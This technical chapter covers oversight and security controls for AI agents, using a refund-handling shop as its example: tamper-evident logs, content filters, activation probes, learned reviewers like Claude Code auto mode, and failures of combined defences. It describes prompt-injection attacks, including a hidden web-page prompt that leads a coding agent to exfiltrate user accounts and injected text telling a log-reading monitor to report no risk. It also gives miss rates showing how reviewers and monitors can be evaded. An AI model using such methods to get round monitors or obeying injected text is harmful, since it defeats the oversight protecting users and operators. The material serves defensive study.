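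The comparison has to start from the payments, because the harness's list of calls would leave out any that bypassed the harness. The comparison also finds only routes that somebody has already used, so it can show that complete mediation has failed but not that it holds.

A missing verdict can also come from faulty logging. In a GitHub bug report, a user describes Claude Code recording tool results but no permission decisions when it ran without an interactive session. The permission checks may have worked normally in those runs. To find out whether the check or the logging is at fault, the shop can send a forbidden refund through the same route on a test system and see whether anything blocks it.

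A payment made after a call was refused is an emergency. An allowed call with no payment matters less, because it usually means that the tool failed or the harness crashed.

### What each log can leave out

The model, the harness and the systems around it can each write a log. Apart from the model's own account, each log has much the same blind spots as a permission check in the same place:

| Writer | What it can record | What it can omit |
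|---|---|---|
| Model | Its own account of what it did and why | Anything; it may also describe a call that never ran |
| Middleware | The context, the call, the verdict and the session | Calls made outside the harness; what a tool's code does after it starts |
| Gateway | Requests that pass through it | Requests by other routes; tools that run in the harness's memory |
| Tool server | What it actually did, such as the payment | Other tools; the ticket; the person behind a shared account |
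| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections | The meaning of an action, such as the order a payment was for; work on other machines |

Joining these logs is most useful when different programs write them. Suppose the middleware logger records a payment of $240, and a faulty plug-in in the harness then changes the amount to $420. A second logger in the same process could also record $240, but the payment service's record shows $420 because it comes from the payment itself.

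The model provider can supply another independent record. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces from its API, hosted agents and developer toolkits. A provider's trace can show a model call that the shop's own logger missed. But if the shop sends both logs through one collector, it can lose both to a single fault.

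Middleware misses the later effects of shell commands, but Anthropic offers a setting that passes the trace identifier to every shell command Claude Code runs. If the command produces OpenTelemetry spans, they appear under the tool call that started it. Most scripts don't produce spans, and an attacker's script won't either.

### Observing the agent from the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to record what such scripts do without relying on the scripts to log it. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux technology that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. It collects two streams of events. The first is the agent's traffic with the model, which the tool reads at the functions where an encryption library such as OpenSSL handles the unencrypted text. The second is the activity of the agent's processes, including starting programs, opening files and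 making network connections.

AgentSight then links the two streams using three kinds of evidence:

- Process ancestry shows whether the agent, or a program it started, performed the action.
- Timing shows whether the action came shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text shows whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the action.

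In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which told it to send the computer's list of user accounts to an attacker as part of the build. The monitoring tool AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model, given the merged trace, flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal and gave the run a high attack score.

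The system slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average and 4.9% at most. That is small enough for everyday use, but the security evaluation covered only one attack and did not measure false alarms. Zheng and colleagues also overstate their evidence when they describe the links as definitive proof of cause. A matching file name within half a second is strong evidence, but timing alone is weak evidence when several agents are working at once. A job handed to a scheduler may run hours later under a different parent process, so neither timing nor ancestry would link it to the model's response.

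AgentSight could record a model's request to refund $240 and a connection to the payment service. An investigator would still need the payment service's log to establish how much money moved.

### A stated reason is not proof of cause

Many logs include the model's explanation of a call, for instance that the model is issuing a refund because the headphones arrived broken. The explanation helps a reader find the relevant part of a long run, but the model writes it from the same context as the call, so a malicious ticket that alters the call can alter the explanation too. An agent tricked by the attack in the AgentSight test may well describe the theft as a necessary build step.

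A complete log can show which text was in the context before the model proposed the refund. FORGE's event graph records this as possible influence. To test whether a sentence in the ticket affected the proposal, an investigator can run the same model on the saved context with and without that sentence. The model's output varies, so each version needs many runs. If the model proposes a refund in 19 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 1 of 20 without it, the sentence probably had a large effect, whatever reason the model gave.

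Such a test requires the full context, the exact model version and its settings. The investigator must also replace the tools with recorded results so that the test doesn't issue another 20 refunds.

### Detecting changes to a log

None of this helps if somebody can edit the log afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, and finding two inputs with the same value is practically impossible. For record r_i, the log stores

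```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

where || means joining the previous hash to the new record. The first record uses a fixed starting value, h_0. Suppose the log contains three records:

```
r_1: call c2 proposes a refund of $240     h_1 = H(h_0 || r_1)
r_2: policy version 7 holds c2             h_2 = H(h_1 || r_2)
r_3: the payment service pays $240 for c2  h_3 = H(h_2 || r_3)
```

These records show a payment without an approval. To hide this, a dishonest employee changes "holds" to "allows" in r_2. An auditor who recomputes H(h_1 || r_2) gets a value that differs from the stored h_2. If the employee also replaces h_2, the mismatch moves to h_3. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that replays the chain in this way and reports the position of the first mismatch.

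An employee with full control of the log can recompute every later hash, and the chain will look correct again. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the latest hash that the employee cannot change:

| What the employee does | Recomputing the chain | Comparing with an outside copy of h_3 and the count of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits r_2 only | Detects it | Detects it |
| Edits r_2 and recomputes h_2 and h_3 | Misses it | Detects it |
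| Deletes r_3 and h_3 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Never logged the payment | Misses it | Misses it |
| Logged a false approval from the start | Misses it | Misses it |

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, explains the third row. The beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its last entries deleted looks like one that never had them. In the system's current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so the system doesn't detect a complete rewrite of the log.

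The more often the shop saves a hash elsewhere, the less recent history an attacker can remove unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots controlled by language models, suggests saving one after every privileged action in high-risk settings and once per task in a simulator. The shop could easily save one after every refund. *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends storage that nobody can overwrite, or a public append-only log. It also gives each record a sequence number and a fixed encoding, so that a verifier can tell a missing record from an altered one.

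A secret key adds protection against people who can write to the log but don't have the key. *VCT* (2026) describes an older scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that changes the key over time, so an attacker who takes over the machine today cannot secretly rewrite yesterday's entries. The attacker can still write false entries from now on.

The last two rows of the table describe the more serious problems for agents. A compromised harness can record an approval that no manager gave, and the chain will preserve the false entry unchanged. The shop needs evidence that the harness cannot produce, such as an approval signed with a key held by the approval service. To find payments missing from the log, it needs the payment service's own records.

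### When the logger fails

The shop has to decide whether the agent may continue when logging fails. For a refund, the harness should save the verdict and the intended payment before it sends the request, and refuse the refund if it can't save them. Order lookups can continue while their records wait in a local queue. If the harness blocked every action when logging failed, anyone who could overload the logger could shut down customer support.

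A failure after the payment is harder to handle because the harness can no longer refuse the payment. The log then shows an execution without an outcome, but the customer may have the money. The harness should mark the result as unknown and check that attempt with the payment service before retrying.

Ordinary monitoring tools are not built to keep every record. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* advises administrators to check that a session count reaches their monitoring system and to look in a debug file if nothing arrives. A session can therefore run without any of its records reaching that system. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling is fine for measuring delays, but it could discard the only record of an unapproved refund. Refund records should go through a separate channel that keeps all of them and raises an alarm when they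 stop arriving.

### Secrets and hostile text in logs

A more complete log of a run can do more damage if it leaks. A customer may put a card number in a ticket, and a tool may return an access key. OpenTelemetry therefore advises against recording instructions, messages and model outputs by default. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing this text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. The shop's monitoring staff could then see that a refund failed without having access to the customer's ticket.

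A logging setting can record more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic, turning on user prompt logging in Cowork also logs the model's responses.

Removing a record to delete personal data breaks a hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by calculating each hash from the decision and a digest (a hash of the content), not from the stored text. It can later erase the encrypted text, and the chain still verifies. The paper describes the erased content as unrecoverable, but anyone who still has the digest of a short, predictable value, such as a card number, can try possible values until one matches, unless the digest depends on a secret key.

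A log also contains text from attackers, and people increasingly use models to read logs. AgentSight's second model receives a trace that includes the hidden prompt from the web page. Zheng and colleagues tested this model only with an attack aimed at the coding agent. An attacker could also add a sentence claiming that the run is an authorised security test and telling the second model to report no risk.

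The shop can limit the damage by giving the log-reading model no tools and letting it raise alarms but not dismiss them. Ordinary code should compare payments with verdicts, since that needs no interpretation. Each record should use a structured format with fixed fields, because in a plain text log a customer could write a ticket containing a line break followed by what looks like a manager's approval. This could fool a person as easily as a model.

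### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

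Articles 19 and 26 require the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it to each keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), addresses delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The new dates depend on the type of system:

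| High-risk system | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also mentions a grace period for some systems already on the market. Michael Cooper, founder of the vendor AGLedger, argues that the amendment changed the dates of the logging duty but not its substance (*AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*, Data Governance Signal).

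*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Article 12 does not require a hash chain or any other cryptographic protection. There is also no harmonised EU standard for logging that a provider could follow to show compliance. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* lists only one published standard for high-risk systems as of October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

An agent that only handles refunds for headphones would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the shop would keep its refund logs for its own reasons. If the shop used a similar agent to screen job applicants, the logging rules would generally apply from December 2027.

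## Content filters and learned reviewers

The shop's permission check can hold a $240 refund because it can read the amount and look up the manager's approval. It can't recognise an injected instruction in a ticket or another customer's card number in an email, so the shop also needs a content filter. Some products also let a model, instead of a person, decide whether an action should run. Both the filter and the model are sometimes wrong, so the shop has to know how often each makes mistakes and whether it returns a result before the refund is paid.

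### Where a filter can act

| Place | What a filter there can catch | What it misses or catches too late |
|---|---|---|
| User input | An attack that somebody types into the conversation | Instructions in tickets, web pages or files that the agent reads later |
| Tool results | An injected instruction, before the model reads it | Anything the tool has already done |
| Tool arguments | A card number in an email or a destructive database command, before the tool runs | A normal-looking call that an injected instruction caused |
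| Final output | Private data in the reply to the customer | Every refund and email the agent made along the way |
| The model's activations (its internal state) | Signs of an attack while the model is still reading or writing | Changes that a plug-in makes to the call afterwards |

In the shop, the customer's complaint reaches the model as a tool result. If a clerk types "Handle ticket 4812", a filter on user input checks that message but not the complaint.

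When a reply streams to the customer piece by piece, a filter that waits for the complete reply reports a card number after the customer has read it. To remove the number in time, the filter has to hold back enough text to recognise it.

### Blocking and parallel filters

A content filter can block the next step until it finishes or run in parallel with that step to avoid a delay. OpenAI warns that when its input guardrails run in parallel, the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail reports a problem.

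Suppose an attacker types a message into the shop's chat that tricks the agent into an undeserved $90 refund. The filter takes 1.5 seconds, the model 0.8 and the payment 0.3:

| Time | With a parallel filter | With a blocking filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Filter and model both start | Filter starts, model waits |
| 0.8 s | Model requests the refund, harness calls the payment service | Filter still running |
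| 1.1 s | Payment service pays $90 | Filter still running |
| 1.5 s | Filter reports an attack, harness stops the run | Filter reports an attack, model never starts |

The parallel filter gives the right answer 0.4 seconds after the payment. The blocking filter saves the $90, but every honest customer waits an extra 1.5 seconds. The shop could also start the model immediately and hold any tool call with outside effects until the filter finishes. The harness would then hold this refund for 0.7 seconds and cancel it, while customers whose questions don't need such a tool would get answers without delay.

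### Pattern rules

The simplest filters look for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a card number. They are fast, and a programmer can see exactly why one matched. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that filters tool arguments this way. It pauses each call, extracts up to 10,000 pieces of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares them with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks and references to password files. If a call exceeds either limit, the system does not check the remaining text and flags the call as suspicious. It then applies any policy rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

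Yuan and colleagues tested it on 48 attacks they selected themselves, and it blocked all of them. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

The filter stopped all 48 test attacks, which shows that its patterns work on the kinds of attack they describe. The attacks came from documented techniques, and only two of them tried to send data out. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a filter that misses 6% would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. They were not a random sample, so the true miss rate could be much higher, and the paper acknowledges that new variants may get through.

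The false-alarm rate is just as specific to the test. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition. An agent that writes reports from a database might trigger this pattern often, while one that never writes queries would not trigger it.

### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise an injected instruction that no fixed pattern describes. It may also learn features of the examples that have little to do with attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors on tool results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. Four of them show how widely the results varied:

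| Detector | False alarms on harmless AgentDojo results | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

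The two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. For the last three columns, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts in each benchmark caused an alarm.

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flags the message "Password updated." as an attack. Liu attributes the gap between the two benchmarks to the form of PIGuard's training examples. The training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu placed in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them no more often than instructions absent from its training data.

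False-alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so they are easier to test in advance than detection rates. The shop can measure them by running candidate detectors on old tickets and order records it knows are harmless. The detection rates are optimistic because Liu chose each threshold on the data used for scoring and the attacks did not adapt to the detector.

A model judge is a general language model that receives the text with a question about it. Liu gave two small models the user's request and a tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best trained detectors did, and at most 15% of those in BIPIA. Part of the gap arises because the question covers only some attackers' goals. A larger judge would probably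 do better, but each check would cost more. Like the agent, any judge can be influenced by the hostile text it reads.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the shop's agents read 10,000 tool results in a week and 10 of them contain an attack. A filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. On average, it raises 9.5 true alarms (95% of 10) and 99.9 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

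The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to agents, is

```
share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)
```

where p is the share of cases that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
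|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's filter | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Half of the 10,000 results are attacks | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal more than perfecting detection, which makes little difference. The last row resembles a typical test set. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test data.

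They also tested detectors that look for hijacked agents in the records of finished runs. One had a 0.879 probability of scoring a random attack above a random harmless run. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. A monitor that asks a language model about each action ranked attacks better, with a probability of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but when using an open model it would raise about nine false alarms for every true one at the same attack rate.

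Whether the filter is practical for the shop depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm stops a task, about 100 harmless tool results a week will interrupt honest customers' tasks. Longer tasks are more likely to be stopped. If false alarms are independent, a task with 20 tool results has an 18% chance of at least one. But if each alarm only triggers a slower and more accurate check, the filter is practical because the shop runs about 109 of those checks instead of 10,000.

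### Activation probes

The first filter in such a cascade should use very little computation. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so only the probe itself adds work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking harmful requests and answers, which used separate classifier models, and reports that they required 23.7% more computation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a simple probe was nearly as hard to defeat as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a probe running on an additional graphics chip reduced a model's output speed by only 0.6%.

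*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with model judges at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen probe and a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack requests, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. On conversations that turned malicious gradually, the probe missed 26% and the judge missed 14%. Using the probe first and sending only the cases it was uncertain about, about 8% of the total, to the judge gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

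The simplest probe averages its score over the whole text. A harmful request among several hundred thousand words of ordinary code hardly changes that average, so this probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. The chosen probe uses the highest-scoring short stretch instead and missed 3%. An agent that reads whole code repositories or mailboxes needs this second kind of probe.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that probes for injected instructions in tool results can get high scores for the wrong reason. In the usual test, a formula that used only position in the conversation and text length did almost as well as a probe. They then tested standard probes at the same points in the same tasks, with the injection removed. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases across six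 open models. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

Adding such cases to the training data and fitting the probe by a better method cut these figures to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probe flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in applications missing from its training data. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text filter on the new examples. On AgentDojo, it distinguished attacks from their harmless counterparts at least as well as the probe. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better training examples rather than access to the model's internals.

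Only whoever runs the model can install a probe. A shop that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to do it, while one that runs an open model can use a library such as the one *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes. Like other filters, the library's probes can run inline, which lets them stop the model before it produces the next token (a word or part of one), or asynchronously, which adds no delay. The operator also chooses whether the request continues or stops when an inline probe times out.

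### Auto mode as a substitute for approval

A learned reviewer judges whether a proposed action should run, as a person does at a permission prompt, whereas the filters described so far judge text. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code still applies the developer's permission rules first, except for very broad allow rules. It then runs file reads and most edits inside the project without review. A second model reviews all other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

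The review has two stages. In the first, the reviewer answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reasons about the action and decides again. Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
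| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also releases some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

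The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool results, which could contain injected instructions. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent still receives the text.

Leaving out tool results also hides facts that the reviewer needs. A command to cancel job 5530 doesn't show who owns the job, and a refund call may not show whose order it refunds. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with nine models in a common review procedure. Even with clear rules about which jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the tool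 results and 4% with them. Ordinary code can sometimes supply the missing fact without showing the reviewer hostile text from the tool results. For example, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work itself before a command that would discard it, and passes the answer to the reviewer.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a system where other people had similar ones. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the reviewer. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did check. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions rather than tasks built around the boundary of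 what the user had allowed.

Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November 2026 to test newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the figures are not a ranking of the reviewers.

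Most of these errors were due to missing information. In 132 of 143 cases, the limit that the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result, so a careful person with the same information would also have had to guess. When the researchers added the limits to the requests, the miss rate on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

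Stronger reviewers did not reliably help. Replacing Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the new model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. The replacement also increased the number of legitimate actions blocked from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224. Even with the limits stated, the Codex reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because the damage looked small or reversible.

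Auto mode does much better on plainly dangerous commands, blocking 89% of them in the experiment where human testers refused 13.6%. After the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, Anthropic improved the reviewer and cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness because only 0.09% succeeded without it.

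According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code denies an action if the reviewer returns no verdict, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it finds them by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must be guaranteed.

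### The case for filters and against relying on them

Filters are useful where no exact rule exists. No programmer can list every way to phrase a malicious instruction, but a filter that catches most malicious instructions leaves fewer for the agent to resist. Different kinds of filter can also catch attacks that the others miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the errors of probes and separate classifiers were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. To succeed in auto mode, an injected instruction has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and result in an action that a reviewer approves without having read the instruction. For routine work, the realistic alternative to these checks is often a tired person who approves everything.

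One argument against relying on filters and learned reviewers is that a detection rate is an average over a test set, while an attacker chooses what to send. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 20 different messages has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

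When a filter misses something, the harm depends on what other controls are in place. If an injected instruction gets through and the agent requests an undeserved refund, the running total still limits the loss to $100 per order unless a manager approves more. No similar control stops an email containing another customer's card number, because the agent has to be able to email customers. The shop can rely less on the filter there if the order lookup returns only the last four digits of a card, so the agent never has a full number to send.

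## How controls that work alone fail together

The shop now has a refund check, a running total, a log, an email filter and perhaps a learned reviewer. Its developers may have tested each one separately, but such tests don't cover cases where one control changes something another depends on, or where two changes that are harmless alone cause harm together.

Software engineers call this problem feature interaction. *Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) defines it as behaviour that appears only when particular features are combined. In the paper's example, one feature of an email program encrypts messages and another forwards them automatically. The program decrypts an incoming message and forwards it to a third person, in plain text if it doesn't have that person's key. Both features work as designed, but the forwarding feature has no record that the message arrived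 encrypted.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that the problem became prominent in the telephone networks of the early 1990s, where, for example, call forwarding and call waiting could compete to handle a call to a busy line. Doshi and colleagues argue that agents have the same problem, because their risks come less from single tool calls than from combinations of tools, data and contexts.

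### A payee's name and the wrong account

Information can get lost between two controls that both work. In an example from *Continuity* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9" based on a verified invoice. The payment service needs an account number, so an adapter (a program that converts requests from one format to another) looks up the merchant and fills in the account. A faulty or compromised adapter fills in an attacker's account instead.

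The final check before the payment finds nothing wrong because the agent may make payments, the amount is correct and the adapter's digital signature is valid. Nothing available to the check shows that the account belongs to merchant 9. Even a one-time permit for this exact payment doesn't help if the system issues it after the adapter has run, because the permit then matches the attacker's payment.

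A signature shows which key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since. It doesn't show that the signer was allowed to perform that step, that the name and the account belong together, or that the approval is still valid. If every component signs its output, all the messages are authentic, but any of them may still be wrong.

Zheng and Yang prove a general version of this point. If two requests differ in only one field and only one of them is acceptable, a component that drops that field makes them identical. Any later check that can't recover the field from a trusted source must then give both requests the same verdict, so it has to refuse both or risk allowing the bad one.

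Computer networks had a similar problem. Devices such as firewalls can change the traffic that passes through them, which makes access rules hard to apply further along. *Enforcing Network-Wide Policies in the Presence of Dynamic Middlebox Actions using FlowTags* (Fayazbakhsh, Chang and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by having the devices add tags that carry the missing context.

### Contracts between controls

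Zheng and Yang's remedy is an assume-guarantee contract for each component. In simplified form, a contract has four parts:

```
C = (A, G, P, M)

A  what the component assumes about its input
G  what it guarantees about its output
P  the fields it must leave unchanged
M  the fields it may change, each with a condition to satisfy
```

Controls fit together if earlier components guarantee everything that later ones assume. The test system has three components:

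| Component | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A trusted issuer has authorised the task, and signed records show the sources of the data | It has preserved the identities, the sources and the action |
| Gateway | The memory component's guarantee | The current policy allows the action |
| Adapter | The gateway's guarantee | The destination is a proper account that corresponds to the approved name |

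The adapter's contract lets it change the destination only if a trusted directory has signed a statement that merchant 9 has this account. A separate verifier compares the statement with the name before the change and the account after it. The statement also identifies the task and the adapter and has an expiry time, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment. The adapter can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the directory's key.

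If a component breaks its contract, the verifier doesn't pass that component's guarantee on to the next one. The operator also decides in advance which key may be used for each step, so the adapter's key can't authorise a new task even though its signatures are valid.

For all this to work, the request has to carry several kinds of information from one component to the next:

- who asked for the task, which agent is acting and what authority it has
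- the source of each important value, such as the invoice that contained the amount
- the exact action in a standard form
- evidence for every value that a component has changed
- the policy version

After verification, the system issues a single-use permit that expires. The payment service compares the permit with the caller, the exact action and the current policy immediately before paying. It also checks whether anyone has withdrawn the authorisation.

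These contracts preserve facts but don't verify them. If the directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, the system pays the wrong account even though all the required records are in order.

### How the contracts did in a test

Zheng and Yang defined 32 classes of fault, such as a dropped source label, a substituted destination or a reused permit. They created 20 variants of each class in each of four domains (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), for a total of 2,560 attacks. They assumed that the attacker already controls the model, so they injected the faults directly and ran no language model.

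| Controls | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| Check on the tool's name | 100% |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway policy and final permit together | 65.6% |
| Full design with contracts | 0% |

The full design also completed all 700 harmless tasks, each of which included a legitimate change from a name to an address. The whole process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding network and model time.

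Zheng and Yang founded the security company ZAST.AI and built both the system and its tests. The 32 faults correspond to rules that the design enforces, so a correct implementation should score zero. The 65.6% also depends on which faults they chose. It equals exactly 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and domain, so the 20 variants of each combination seem to have added little.

In tests that removed one check at a time, faults got through in 24 of the 128 combinations without the checks on whether components obeyed their contracts, and in 8 without the check on the evidence for changed values. Removing one check on authority let no faults through, because other checks caught the same faults.

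### Defences that damage each other's input

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of defences against prompt injection on agents with real models. Without defences, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80% of harmless tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. With two defences, one that marks the boundaries of tool results and one that limits the available tools, the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With a stack of four other defences, no attacks succeeded in the same test, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks.

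The four defences did better only on attack rate, and when Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each complete stack, 8% succeeded against either one. The larger stack had lost nearly all of its usefulness without gaining any protection against these attacks.

Of the 38 failed tasks, 30 failed because of interactions between the defences. One defence marks untrusted text by inserting an eight-character string. In one task, it added this string to a file number, 3, and the file tool then reported that no such file existed.

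Another defence removes text that resembles a command but skips anything shorter than eight characters. In a separate trial with both defences running, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The strings inserted by the first defence made the seven-character title long enough for the second to process. The second defence removed "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote "me". Running the defences in the opposite order solved this problem. Order therefore matters here, as it does for middleware, and a restart can change that order.

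The most effective repair to the four-defence stack was to preserve the record of where each cleaned value came from. This raised the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 5% to 35%, and all the original attacks still failed. However, the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as it did without defences.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes wrapping four defences for an agent's memory around one another, which cut one of them off from the stored data and made it fail on every question. The crash was easy to notice, but the paper points out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks on six layered safeguards succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from their separate results.

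The shop therefore has to test its complete set of controls together, on honest requests as well as attacks.

### One new permission and one new memory

Harm can also come from two changes that are each safe alone, even when no information is lost. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies harnesses that update their own memories, prompts, skills (reusable procedures) and tools based on experience.

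Suppose the harness lets members of an authorised group use the bank accounts on record. One update adds Bob to the group. Another adds a company account to the agent's memory. There are four cases to compare:

| | Account not in memory | Account in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob not in the group | Safe | Safe, because Bob has no permission |
| Bob in the group | Safe, because there is no account to use | Bob can use the company account |

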